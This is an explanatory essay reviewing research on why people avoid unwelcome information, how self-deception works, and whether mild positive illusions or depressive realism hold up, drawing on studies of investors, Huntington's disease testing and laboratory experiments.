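Some people avoid looking at information that might be unwelcome, which economists call the ostrich effect. *The ostrich effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) compared share prices with how often people checked their investments online. Together, Swedish savers looked at their state pension accounts without changing anything about 9,800 times a day. When share prices were 1% higher relative to their average over the previous four days, savers looked 120 to 140 more times a day, an increase of just over 1%. At the American investment company Vanguard, the same rise went with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins a day, or about 4 to 6%.

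Karlsson and colleagues argue that knowing about a loss hurts more than suspecting it. In the simplest version of their model, an investor hears the market news and can either look at his own account now or wait until the result reaches him anyway. If he looks, he feels the news at 1 + α times its size. If he waits, he feels it at its ordinary size now and feels a fraction θ of it again later, because he hasn't fully got used to it. The advantage of looking is therefore

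(α − θ) × expected gain or loss

Suppose α is 0.5 and θ is 0.2. If the news suggests that he has lost $100, looking feels like losing $150 and waiting feels like losing $120, so he waits. If it suggests that he has gained $100, he looks immediately. Neither choice is a mistake, because the model assumes that he knows how he will feel and doesn't need the information for anything else.

*Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) followed 100,000 Vanguard retirement accounts through 2007 and 2008 and found that logins were 9.5% lower on days after the market fell. Investors may check their accounts to help them trade, but that doesn't explain the pattern well. They logged in far more often than they traded, and after a good week more of them logged in on both Saturday and Sunday, although prices don't change at weekends. Newspaper coverage didn't account for the effect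 either.

Of the investors whose logins clearly depended on the previous day's market, 79% logged in less after a fall, but 21% logged in more. Among those who owned no shares, 33% logged in less and 67% logged in more, perhaps because a falling market made their choice not to own shares look better. People who avoided looking in 2007 had some tendency to do so again in 2008, with a correlation of 0.39 (or 0.17 when Sicherman and colleagues compared only people's ranks).

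The effect reversed when the market had fallen by more than about 3%. People then logged in more than they did after a flat day. Most of these falls came during the financial crisis of late 2008, so the evidence is limited, but people may avoid moderately bad news and still check when the news is very bad.

### A test that few people take

Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age. Someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and a blood test can show for certain whether they do. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used records of 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test when they joined a study. About 7% took it over the next ten years, although it costs only $200 to $300, or perhaps twice that with counselling.

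Doctors regularly examined these people for signs of the disease, and the people estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. As the true chance rose from 50% towards 100%, their average estimate rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. Among people whose signs made doctors at least 99% sure they carried the gene, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying it.

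Untested people also lived much as if they were healthy. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't. Those who were unsure retired at about the same rate as people who knew they didn't carry it.

Oster and colleagues explain this with Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, in which people balance the pleasure of a hopeful belief against the harm from acting on it. Suppose a woman believes she is healthy and plans accordingly. A good test result changes nothing. A bad result takes away her hope, which is worth δ, but saves her from plans that would cost her Ω. If her true chance of carrying the gene is p and the test costs C, the test is worth

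p(Ω − δ) − C

With Ω at 0.5, δ at 0.4 and C at 0.06, the test is worth −0.01 when her chance of having the disease is 50% and +0.02 when it is 80%. This fits the finding that people took the test more often as signs of the disease increased. If hope is worth more to her than good planning, she should never take the test.

Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, offer a different explanation for the optimism. The disease damages parts of the brain that people need to recognise their own symptoms. In one study they cite, half of the participants who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first, even though they knew they carried the gene. Oster's model also predicts that the share of people who say they have no risk will never rise as the signs get clearer, but in her data this share was highest among people with the clearest signs.

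The most striking figures may therefore partly reflect the illness rather than hope. Brain damage is a much poorer explanation for people with no symptoms, and only about 5% of people took the test before they noticed any. But people without symptoms were also much less optimistic, estimating their risk at about 40% when it was actually 50%.

### Protecting feelings or serving a purpose

Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, call not looking at something active avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would refuse it even if it were free. They distinguish avoidance that protects feelings from avoidance that serves a practical purpose. As an example of the practical kind, a nervous speaker may skip the video of his last talk because watching it would make him perform worse. Similarly, a union leader may avoid asking members whether they would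 accept the employer's first offer because she can bargain better if she doesn't know.

The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. *Genetic Testing for Huntington's Declined Due to Lack of Effective Treatments*, in Huntington's Disease News, reports on a study of why people refuse the test. The lack of a treatment sounds like a practical reason, but the result would still help someone decide when to retire or whether to have children. Perhaps it matters because a bad result would cause dread and leave people with little they could do about the disease. In an experiment that Golman and colleagues cite, 33 to 47% of people wanted a test for a condition with no treatment, and 80 to 93% wanted the test when the condition was treatable.

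People who pay not to know something are less likely to have practical reasons for avoiding it. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, who offered people tests for two types of herpes. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first type, and 16% did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious. Eil and Rao gave people hints about their scores on an intelligence test or how attractive others had rated them. Those who got discouraging hints were less likely to want the full result, and some paid to avoid it. So some people avoid information to protect their feelings, though most people in the herpes experiment didn't pay to do so.

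### How a small aversion grows

People may avoid unwelcome evidence without ever deciding to. In 2010 a writer called Roko introduced the term "ugh field" on the online forum LessWrong for a subject that someone has learned to avoid thinking about because thinking about it has repeatedly been unpleasant. A *Guardian* column gives the example of a young adult who has a few bad experiences with missed credit card bills and penalty fees.

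A critic that learns from prediction errors could produce a habit of leaving bills unopened. Suppose the first few bills a woman opens each cause her 8 points of distress, so her brain learns to predict −8 for opening one. Opening the next bill would cause only 2 points of distress, while leaving it would lead to a late fee that causes 5. The fee is weeks away and her brain doesn't connect it with the delay, so it predicts 0 for putting the bill in a drawer. She puts it in the drawer and feels relieved, and the relief makes her a little more likely to do the same tomorrow.

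She has only decided not to open this bill tonight. Tomorrow she faces the same choice, but the drawer will seem slightly more appealing. The aversion can also spread to whatever comes before a bill, such as the sound of the post arriving or the thought of money. Dopamine responses move in much the same way to the earliest cue that predicts a reward.

This explanation is plausible, but the studies of investors don't test it. They show that people look less when they expect bad news, which could happen without any learned aversion. To test the explanation, researchers would have to follow people from their first few bad experiences and see whether each postponement makes the next one more likely.

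### Discounting bad news

People who do look at unwelcome evidence may still discount it. In 2011 Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked people how likely they were to suffer misfortunes such as illness or robbery, told them the average risk, and asked them again. People changed their estimates more when the average risk was lower than they had guessed than when it was higher.

Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that ordinary Bayesian updating could produce the same pattern, and Burton and colleagues renewed the objection in 2022. In an invented example, a woman knows that her risk of each of two diseases is half the average because she has never smoked. She thinks the average risk is 40% for the first disease and 10% for the second, so she puts her own risk at 20% and 5%. The researcher then tells her that the averages are actually 10% and 40%. She correctly changes her own figures to 5% and 20%,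 a shift of 15 points for each disease.

However, the researcher compares each average with the volunteer's first estimate of her own risk. The average is 10 points better than her estimate for the first disease and 35 points worse for the second. She therefore seems to have moved 15 points after 10 points of good news, but only 15 after 35 points of bad news. People with twice the average risk would show the opposite pattern, so this problem matters most when the volunteers are healthier than average.

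Burton and colleagues also found uneven updating about neutral events, which people have little reason to hope for or fear. But Garrett and Sharot replied to Shah in 2017 that the bias remained after they corrected what they saw as flaws in the critics' experiments, and that it appeared for pleasant events too. Engelmann and colleagues point out that the original studies didn't vary what people wanted, so they can't show that desire caused the difference. *The effect of induced optimism on the optimistic update bias* (2020) describes training meant to make people more optimistic before the task, but the training didn't change their general optimism.

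Studies of how people respond to news about their own abilities and looks give somewhat better evidence. Eil and Rao found that people raised their opinion of their intelligence or looks after good news but didn't lower it as much after bad news. Möbius and colleagues (2022) found that people responded more to good news about their ability than to bad news, but responded to both less than Bayes' rule requires. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance she did well on a test, and she gets feedback that is right three times in four. She should move to 75% if the feedback is good and 25% if it is bad. If she moves to 65% and 40% instead, and weighs later feedback in the same way, one good and one bad report will leave her at about 55%, when they should cancel out and leave her at 50%.

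Later experiments on ability have had mixed results, according to Engelmann and colleagues. This may be partly because people update differently depending on whether they expect to learn the truth soon, as Drobner's experiment suggested. Results from experiments with money are also mixed. Barron found no difference in how people updated after good and bad news about their chance of winning a prize. But in a study that Golman and colleagues cite, people offered more for a gamble after good news about its odds and didn't offer less after bad news.

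Sometimes people respond more to bad news than to good news. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who strongly believed in climate change revised their forecasts more after hearing that warming would be worse than expected. They may have given more weight to news that agreed with what they already believed, even though it was unwelcome.

Overall, there is better evidence that people avoid unwelcome information than that they discount it. Avoidance appears in records of real behaviour from two countries, and some people will pay for it. It is also fairly consistent in the same person from year to year. Engelmann and colleagues cite a study in which discounting bad news about oneself in one task did not reliably predict doing so in two others, though the measurements were noisy.

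### Why avoidance is closer to exploitation

Discounting bad news slows the correction of a belief but doesn't necessarily stop it. Suppose someone puts her risk of an illness at 20% when it is 60%, and each accurate report should move her a quarter of the remaining distance to 60%. If she gives the reports half the weight they deserve, ten of them will still bring her to about 50%, whereas she will stay at 20% if she reads none.

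Avoiding evidence also keeps people from correcting the value prediction that makes them avoid it. The woman with the bills predicts a value of −8 for opening the next one, when the real value is −2. Opening a few mild bills would correct this prediction, but she leaves them all in the drawer. Her brain also predicts 0 for leaving them there, when the late fee makes the real value −5. She doesn't learn this because the notice about the fee arrives in another envelope that she doesn't open.

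Her case meets all four conditions for exploitation. A learned evaluator guides her choice, she picks the option it scores highest, that score is too high, and she ends up worse off than if she had chosen by tossing a coin. Someone who discounts bad news might also meet the conditions, but that person still receives some of the evidence that could correct them.

Real cases are less clear, because avoidance may do more good than harm. Oster and colleagues don't consider refusing the Huntington's test a mistake. Sicherman and colleagues found that investors who avoid checking their accounts when markets fall also tend to trade less then, which may keep them from panic selling. But some avoidance is plainly dangerous. Golman and colleagues cite a study in which women with symptoms of breast cancer waited longer to see a doctor if their symptoms were getting worse.

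People may also overestimate how much avoidance protects their feelings. Golman and colleagues say that knowing the worst often causes less anxiety than suspecting it. In a study they cite, people whose bowel operations were permanent grew happier over six months, until they were about as happy as the general population, while people whose operations might be reversed grew less happy. This is only indirect evidence, because the researchers didn't ask patients to predict their feelings or offer them information they could avoid. If people do expect certainty to hurt more than it does, avoidance also keeps them from finding out that they are wrong.

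## Who is fooled in self-deception?

A woman who hides her bills in a drawer has to recognise them as bills, so she must know something about what she is avoiding. This makes self-deception hard to understand. When one person deceives another, the deceiver usually knows the truth and the victim doesn't. If she is both deceiver and victim, it seems she must know the truth and not know it.

*Real Self-Deception* (Mele, 1998) splits the problem of self-deception into two puzzles. The static puzzle is how a woman could believe both that her husband is faithful and that he isn't. The dynamic puzzle is how she could get into that state, because if she set out to fool herself, she would know what she was doing and the trick should fail.

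### Divided minds and biased thinking

One solution is to divide the mind. The psychologists Gur and Sackeim proposed in the 1970s that a self-deceived person holds both beliefs at once, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for staying unaware. In their experiments, some people who heard a recording of their own voice denied it was theirs, while their skin showed the electrical response that usually goes with recognising it. Mele replies that a bodily reaction isn't a belief. Other researchers found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the response may indicate only that a voice is familiar.

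*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes a stroke patient who seemed unaware of anything on his left. He hesitated before saying that there was no target on an empty screen, presumably because he was still searching. But when there was a target on his left, he denied it almost immediately, about as fast as he detected targets on his right. Something in his brain must have found the target and ended the search. However, a single patient with brain damage is weak evidence about everyone else.

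Mele's solution is that no part of the person intends to deceive. In his example, Sam has always had good reason to trust his wife, Sally. Lately she has been coming home late twice a week, and a friend has seen her at the theatre with another man. Sam reasons that if she were having an affair she would hide it, so the public outings show that she is innocent. He is wrong, but he has not learned of the affair and then set out to hide it from himself. His wish makes some evidence more vivid and brings some explanations to mind, and he then looks for confirmation of those explanations, as people ordinarily do.

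People can deceive themselves on purpose, but such cases are very different from Sam's. Mele imagines a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, knowing that he will later read the entry and believe it.

William Talbott, a critic of Mele's view, asked why desire biases people on some occasions and not on others. In Mele's example, Don wants his article to be ready for submission and later wants its rejection to be a mistake. He may want both equally and have equally good evidence in each case, yet he spends an extra week checking the article and fools himself only about the rejection. Talbott argues that Don must have made a hidden decision to deceive himself about the rejection. Mele answers that something must have caused that decision, and whatever it was could have caused the bias directly. Perhaps Don was afraid of submitting a bad article but had little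 to lose by misjudging the referees. A value predictor that had learned from his earlier mistakes would produce the same pattern.

### Cheating on one's own diagnosis

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, reports the best-known experiment on the puzzle. In it, 38 students held a forearm in cold water until they could no longer bear it. The experimenters then told them, falsely, that people have one of two types of heart, and that exercise changes tolerance of cold differently in each type. Some heard that exercise increases tolerance in people with a bad heart, and others that it reduces it. After a minute on an exercise bike, the students put their forearm back in the water.

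Most students' tolerance shifted in the direction that indicated a healthy heart, although holding on longer can't improve anyone's heart. Most denied having tried to change their tolerance. The minority who admitted trying were pessimistic about their hearts, so their attempt at self-deception had failed.

Quattrone and Tversky concluded that the students who denied trying believed both that they had tried and that they hadn't. Mele thinks the first belief is unnecessary. The students wanted a healthy heart and thought a longer or shorter time would be a sign of one, and this could affect how long they lasted even if they didn't believe, at any level, that they were doing it on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that this explanation attributes too much to motivation. Unlike Sam, who only misreads evidence, these students produced it. Some process had to register both their natural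 limit and the false one in order to shift their tolerance.

Byrnes's model suggests an answer to this objection. Suppose a student normally pulls her arm out when the pain reaches 40 points. If the thought of a healthy heart makes each extra second a little more appealing, she waits until 45. Nothing in her brain has to compare the two limits, or even represent the lower one. This is only a possible mechanism, and the experiment didn't measure what made the students hold on.

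Later work supports the basic finding. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed their pain tolerance to produce good news about the future quality of their skin, while their ratings of their own effort indicated the opposite. The paper suggests that people are unsure how much they control such behaviour and use this uncertainty to their advantage. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) make the related proposal that people can take an action as a sign of something only if the situation is vague enough for them to treat the action as observed rather than chosen. They tested this in four experiments with a dot-tracking task.

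### Signalling to oneself

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec built a model in which people act partly to learn something good about themselves. The value of an action x is

V(x) = u(x, θ₀) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x)

where θ is a trait that the person cares about and can't observe directly, and θ₀ is its true value. The first term is the ordinary value of the action. In the second, v(θ) is how good or bad it would feel to discover that the trait is θ, p(θ | x) is the probability she gives this after seeing what she did, and λ is how much such news matters to her.

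Suppose keeping her arm in the water for another ten seconds causes a student 3 points of pain, a healthy heart is worth 20 points of relief and λ is 1. She takes her own behaviour at face value, so holding on raises her estimate that her heart is healthy from 50% to 80%. The 6 points of relief she gains outweigh the pain, and she keeps her arm in the water.

Now suppose she knows that she tends to hold on for the sake of good news. Holding on is then no evidence about her heart, so her estimate stays at 50%. But giving up would look like a clear sign of a bad heart and lower her estimate to 20%. The difference is still worth 6 points, so she holds on even though doing so doesn't reassure her.

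This second case may explain why people get angry when someone challenges a belief they seem to hold. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student who had nothing to show for about six years of work and announced that she would finish within the year. A friend laughed and told her she never would, and she threw her sherry in his face. Someone who had only misread the evidence would have no reason to be so upset. She may have known that she was unlikely to finish, in which case she was not fooled but needed to keep saying otherwise to avoid admitting it.

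They tested the model on 85 Princeton students. Each student judged whether 100 Korean characters, which looked like abstract shapes to them, were more male or more female, earning 2 cents for each answer that matched the majority view of an earlier group. They then judged the same characters again in a different order, but before seeing each one, they guessed whether it would look male or female. A correct guess also earned 2 cents. In one group, the three best guessers would each win $40. In the other, the three students who judged the characters most accurately would each win $40.

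A student who guesses "male" and then sees a female-looking character can call it male and feel that she guessed well. Calling it male can't make the guess correct, and it will probably cost her 2 cents. Yet students in the guessing-bonus group reversed their original judgment 49% of the time when it contradicted their guess and 16% of the time when it agreed. In the other group, the figures were 40% and 22%.

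Engelmann and colleagues point out that confirmation bias could also produce this result, since someone who has just guessed "male" may look for male features whether or not she hopes to be right. The effect also appeared in the group with little reason for self-deception. Confirmation bias alone should affect both groups equally, so the difference between them is better evidence of self-deception. But Engelmann and colleagues describe one group as having a large prize and little reward for accuracy, and the other as having the reverse, so the second group may simply have looked at the characters more carefully.

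Students with a moderate bias confirmed their guesses 63% of the time and felt surer of their answers after doing so. The 30 most biased students confirmed theirs 76% of the time but gained no confidence. Their accuracy also fell from 66.2% to 62.8%, which cost them about 7 cents each. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think these students couldn't believe that random guesses were right three times in four, and kept confirming them because admitting the truth would have ended their hopes of the bonus. However, the researchers didn't measure awareness. The most biased students also confirmed their guesses very quickly, so they may have tired of the task and pressed the same key twice, although they had been the most accurate at the start.

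Other experiments test whether people take credit for scores they got by cheating. In *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, people who had been able to see the answers to one test predicted higher scores on the next than a control group did, but scored no better. *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception* reports that negative feedback reduced this effect in a similar design. Some of these people may have fooled themselves about their ability. But they may instead have been trying to fool the experimenter, because a low prediction from someone who had cheated would look like a confession.

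### Fooling other people

The biologist Robert Trivers thinks self-deception evolved to help people deceive others. A liar may give herself away with shifty eyes, sweaty palms or a croaky voice. If she believes what she says, she has no nervousness to hide, so natural selection could favour people who deceive themselves first. In later versions of the theory, sincere belief also takes less mental effort than lying and brings a milder punishment if others discover the truth.

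If Trivers is right, self-deception exploits the way the listener has learned to judge honesty from faces and voices. The speaker's own value predictions may be accurate, since being believed benefits her. Her self-deception would then not be a fault in her brain's value learning.

Mele points out that Trivers's theory works better without a divided mind. An unconscious belief in the truth could still make someone sweat, as it supposedly did in the voice experiments, whereas a person who never acquires the true belief has no hidden belief to reveal.

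There is some evidence that wanting to persuade affects belief. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by two of them, Schwardmann and van der Weele, as showing that people deceive themselves because they want to be persuasive. In the debates that Schwardmann and van der Weele studied with Tripodi, people also persuaded themselves of the side they argued. But someone who prepares one side of a debate spends hours thinking of reasons for it, like the designer who works out how her widget will succeed. The debater could end up convinced even if being convinced didn't help persuade the audience.

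*Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* tested the claim about mental effort and reports that self-deception reduces that effort by impairing memories that would otherwise come to mind involuntarily. It also reports that people deceive themselves more when their minds are already busy. The experiments relied on self-reports, which is a weakness because the participants may have been deceived about themselves.

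### Fooling one's own planner

John Wentworth's *Why Motivated Reasoning?* argues that the goal of persuading others explains only some cases of self-deception. It fits a man who promises to collect his partner at six, stays talking for two more hours and convinces himself that this was reasonable, because he will argue his case better if he believes it. It fits less well when people invent excuses even though an apology would obviously serve them better. It hardly fits someone playing a game who decides at 10 pm that another half hour won't matter, because nobody else is there to persuade. He could be justifying himself to an imaginary audience, but the theory would not have predicted this.

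In Wentworth's alternative, the short-sighted planner uses excuses to get the long-sighted planner's approval. He believes this makes people worse off and always has. He suggests that natural selection hasn't removed it because general long-range planning is recent and the human brain is still far from optimized. The older, short-sighted planner already searched for outputs that soon led to something pleasant, and when the long-sighted planner evolved, the older one began to search for outputs that got its approval too. Wentworth therefore expects motivated reasoning to be rare in other mammals, and says that finding plenty of it in them would be good evidence that it is useful.

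Byrnes replied that no special explanation is needed. People don't ask why humans never evolved the ability to fly, because no small genetic change would produce it. If humans and other mammals plan by searching for appealing thoughts, as in his valence model, they will naturally discover that they can avoid an unpleasant possibility by not thinking about it. Removing this flaw might require a completely different way of planning. He also doubts that anyone knows whether mice engage in motivated reasoning, or how to find out.

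The two views are compatible, as another commenter noted, since a conflict between planners could be one case of Byrnes's more general failure. Wentworth thinks the long-sighted planner's judgment of what is good for the player gets exploited, while Byrnes thinks it is whatever rates a thought as appealing, which doesn't require a second planner.

Another commenter compared motivated reasoning with reward hacking and suggested that it might arise whenever one part of a system generates options and another evaluates them. Frightened children, for example, cover their eyes, which blocks the warning without removing the danger.

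### When the excuse is informative

People also make up reasons after they have acted, and then come to believe them. Cushman (2019) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that this can be useful. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and social norms rather than from weighing consequences. These influences often contain good information that reasoning can't reach directly. A person can recover some of that information by asking what beliefs would have made an action sensible, and then use it in later decisions.

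For instance, Cushman cites a study that found that food taboos in Fiji protect people against marine toxins. A woman there might refuse a certain fish out of custom and explain that it is bad for her. She never considered her health, so she is wrong about why she refused, but the fish is in fact bad for her. If someone later offers her soup made from it, she can work out that she should refuse that too.

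This depends on where the action came from. If the man at the computer stays up and then concludes that he must not need much sleep, he has learned something false from a bad decision, and that belief will make tomorrow's decision worse. Cushman explains why a brain might in general draw conclusions from its own behaviour, but doesn't show that a particular excuse is informative. Self-signalling makes the problem worse, because an action that someone chooses for what it will seem to show about her is a poor source of information about her. Wentworth adds, half joking, that his short-sighted planner would like nothing better than to conclude that "motivated reasoning is secretly rational".

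### When nobody is watching

These explanations make different predictions about beliefs that nobody else will ever hear about.

| Explanation | Who or what is misled | With no audience |
|---|---|---|
| Trivers: persuasion | Other people | Little bias, except from habit |
| Mijović-Prelec and Prelec: self-signalling | The person's reading of her own actions, if she takes them at face value | Bias when an action could reveal something she cares about |
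| Wentworth: two planners | The long-sighted planner | Bias when an excuse allows something pleasant soon |
| Byrnes: search for appealing thoughts | Whatever rates the thoughts | Bias wherever a thought appeals and mistakes go uncorrected |
| Cushman: rationalization | Often nobody | People still explain their actions to themselves, sometimes correctly |

People can be biased in private too. In Engelmann and colleagues' shock and loss experiments, participants had nobody to persuade but still leaned towards the safe answer. Investors who don't log in after a bad day have no audience either. So persuasion can't be the only cause, though a habit that evolved for dealing with others might continue when people are alone. To measure how much an audience adds, researchers could give everyone the same evidence, tell a random half beforehand that they will have to argue for one side, and stop both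 halves from preparing arguments.

Separating Wentworth's view from Byrnes's is harder. Suppose a man has saved for 20 years to buy a house by the sea and never reads about coastal erosion. If he gave up the plan, he could spend the money now, so a planner that weighs only the near future should favor finding a reason to drop it. Byrnes's model predicts that he will avoid the subject anyway, because the house appeals to him. But reading about erosion would also upset him immediately, so a short-sighted planner would steer him away from it as well.

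## Are mild positive illusions good for people?

A man who wrongly thinks he drives better than most people is harder to classify than the woman with the unopened bills. His belief is false, but it may make him happier and do him no harm. A belief exploits the evaluator only if it leaves the person with less of whatever the evaluator learned to predict. If flattering beliefs improve people's lives, a brain that favours them may be valuing them correctly, even though they are false.

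### The case for illusions

*Illusion and Well-Being* (Taylor and Brown, 1988) argued that most healthy people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events, and expect a better future than the evidence supports. It called these tendencies illusions because they are lasting errors in one direction. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists had held nearly the opposite view, that seeing oneself and the world accurately was a mark of mental health.

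People tend to rate their own driving above other people's, and in one survey 60% thought they were happier than most people. People also think they have more control over dice if they throw the dice themselves, and they expect to have fewer accidents and illnesses than their peers.

Taylor and Brown then took the usual criteria of mental health, left out accuracy, and asked whether illusions help with the rest: happiness, caring about others, and creative and productive work. Their most plausible argument is that illusions help people persist. If each job application has a 10% chance of success, someone who gives up after three has a 27% chance of getting a job, while someone who overrates her chances and sends ten has a 65% chance. However, someone who judged her chances accurately would also send ten if she wanted the job enough. The illusion helps only people who would otherwise give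 up too soon, like Bénabou and Tirole's student who won't revise unless she is overconfident.

Most of the evidence was correlational, as Taylor and Brown acknowledged. In one experiment they cite, researchers led some people to credit themselves for a success or blame the task for a failure. These people felt better afterwards than those led to the opposite explanations. This shows that a flattering explanation can lift someone's mood for a while, which is only a small part of the theory.

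Taylor and Brown also explain how illusions last. Friends rarely criticise people to their faces, and people doubt the criticism they do hear. Someone who can't deny that she dances badly may decide that dancing doesn't matter and stop going to dances. But the same habits can sustain harmful beliefs. Taylor and Brown say illusions could lead people to choose an unsuitable career, persist with a hopeless task, neglect their health or fail to prepare for a flood.

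### An illusion compared with what?

Colvin and Block (1994) examined the logic and evidence behind this theory in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health* and concluded that it remained unproven. Part of the dispute is about how to tell whether someone has an illusion.

Most people can be better than average, although Taylor and Brown relied heavily on the argument that they can't. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the average is one accident and nine of the ten drivers are better than average. Most people can't be in the better half, so if 80% of people put themselves there, at least 30% of the whole group must be wrong. But a survey can't show which people those are, so any link between high self-ratings and happiness could come from the people who are right.

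People also judge themselves by different standards, so a careful driver and a fast one may each be better than most by her own idea of good driving. Taylor and Brown (1994) reply in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* that choosing a convenient standard is one of the ways people keep up an illusion. This is only partly convincing, because a careful driver who thinks she drives carefully has made no mistake. They have a better answer to the suggestion that students at elite universities really are above average. Students also rate themselves above others at their own university, and patients rate themselves above others with the same disease.

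Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by comparing people's estimates of themselves with an outside standard, such as test scores for intelligence. Leadership and kindness have no such test, so researchers often use ratings by friends, which can introduce a new error.

Imagine that Anna and Ben both rate their own leadership at 7 out of 10. Their friends like Anna more and give her 8 and Ben 4. Measured against their friends' ratings, Ben overrates himself by 3 points and Anna underrates herself by 1. The same friends then rate how happy each of them seems, and they rate Anna higher because they think better of her in general. It looks as if Ben's illusion has made him unhappy, although he and Anna rated themselves the same.

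Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, found this error in some well-known studies. In the three studies of well-being that used the method, people who overrated themselves seemed worse off, with a correlation of −0.17. In studies that avoided it, they seemed better off.

### Feeling better and being liked

In a 2019 meta-analysis, Dufner and colleagues combined 299 samples, totaling 126,916 people, to study self-enhancement, the tendency to hold an unrealistically good opinion of oneself. They measured well-being by life satisfaction, good and bad moods, and depression. They looked separately at how other people saw the self-enhancers.

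| What self-enhancement predicted | Studies | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating of well-being | 237 | 0.18 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| The same, when an outside standard defined self-enhancement | 25 | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.23 |
| Others' rating of the person's well-being | 29 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Mental health experts' rating of it | 6 | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.32 |
| Later well-being, allowing for earlier well-being | 10 | 0.14 (regression coefficient) | 0.09 to 0.19 |
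| General opinion of strangers | 22 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| General opinion of people who knew them | 30 | −0.04 | −0.09 to 0.01 |

Self-enhancers seem to feel somewhat better than other people, but the correlation is 0.18, so self-enhancement accounts for only about 3% of the variation in well-being. The correlation was similar in the United States and East Asia, and among people facing illness or other hardship.

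A critic on the blog Replication Index objects that such a link can arise just because people rate both their own traits and their own happiness. Someone who exaggerates her intelligence may exaggerate her happiness too. Ratings by other people therefore matter more, and they also show a link, though a weaker one. The experts' ratings are the most encouraging, but they come from only 681 people.

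Cause and effect are harder to separate. Self-enhancement predicted later well-being even after researchers controlled for initial well-being. But Dufner and colleagues also cite studies in which happier people later became more self-enhancing, so each may increase the other. *Self-enhancement and physical health* (Sedikides, 2022) cites evidence that the link is partly heritable. Some of the same genes may make people both cheerful and pleased with themselves, in which case giving people an illusion would benefit them less than the correlation suggests.

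It is also unclear whether the error itself helps. Someone who scores 70 on a test and thinks she scored 70 may be just as content as someone who scores 50 and thinks he scored 70. If so, the benefit comes from having a high opinion of oneself, whether or not it is correct. In 2019 Humberg and colleagues compared six such hypotheses using five studies and 2,823 people. A high self-opinion predicted most outcomes best, though overrating oneself had some effects of its own.

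The illusion may still be useful. The person who scored 50 can't easily raise his score, so overrating himself may be his only way to think highly of himself. But researchers who correct for test scores can't assume that any remaining benefit comes from being wrong. The Varsity's *Self-insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019) reports that a similar analysis by He and Côté supported none of their five hypotheses about self-knowledge and adjustment. They did see some patterns that might favour self-enhancement.

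Baumeister (1989) proposed that a slight to moderate distortion is best, because it brings the pleasure of an illusion without much risk of acting on it. The worried employee in the earlier example was similar, since a small bias did more good than harm. Humberg and colleagues found little support for Baumeister's proposal, and Dufner and colleagues couldn't test it because very few studies had looked for a point at which more self-enhancement stops helping. The idea that positive illusions should be mild therefore rests more on theory than on measurement.

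Other people's opinions of a self-enhancer depend on what she exaggerates and how well they know her. Strangers like self-enhancers slightly more than they like other people, but people who know them don't. Those who exaggerate their competence and drive seem more capable to others (0.21) but less warm (−0.10), while those who exaggerate their kindness seem kinder (0.12). Exaggerating competence and drive may well help at a job interview, but it could be a handicap later, when the new employee needs her colleagues' cooperation.

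### Sadder but wiser?

If contented people overrate themselves, unhappy people may judge things more accurately, an idea psychologists call depressive realism. It comes largely from experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979, using students with and without symptoms of depression.

On each trial, a student chose whether to press a button, and a green light then came on or stayed off. At the end she estimated how much control she had over the light, from 0 to 100%. The correct answer was

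control = % of presses followed by light − % of non-presses followed by light

A participant had 50% control if the light came on after 75% of presses and 25% of non-presses, and no control if it came on 75% of the time whether or not she pressed.

In four experiments that Alloy and Abramson summed up as "sadder but wiser", depressed students judged their control over a light quite accurately. Nondepressed students overestimated their control when they had none but the light came on often or won them money. They underestimated it when they had control but the outcome was unwelcome.

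This task has the great advantage of a correct answer. But judging control over a light in a laboratory is very different from judging one's career or marriage, and the depressed participants were students with symptoms, not people in treatment. Also, anyone who habitually gives low answers will look accurate when the true answer is zero. The problems in which students did have control partly address this. The depressed students judged those accurately too, but so did the other students when nothing was at stake.

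Differences in behaviour could also look like differences in realism. Suppose a student presses the button on 36 of 40 trials, and so sees only four trials without a press. If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not she presses, there is a 26% chance that it will come on in two or fewer of those four, which would make pressing seem useful. For a student who presses on half the trials, the chance that the light will come on in 10 or fewer of the other 20 is about 1%. A more passive person would therefore judge the button's effect more accurately simply because she had seen more trials without a press.

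In 2012 Moore and Fresco combined 75 studies of depressive realism, with 7,305 participants in total. Depressed people were less biased, but by only 0.07 standard deviations, and on average both groups were too positive. The difference was 0.15 in studies without an objective standard and only 0.03 in studies with one, which were best able to detect the effect.

*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) then repeated the button task with 246 online workers and 134 students, following a plan registered in advance and adding a separate test of overconfidence. Depressive symptoms were unrelated to either the illusion of control or overconfidence. Don Moore, one of the researchers, said in a university news release reported by HealthDay (2022) that the results had undermined his own belief in depressive realism. The results are weaker evidence about people with severe depression, since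 most participants were not patients.

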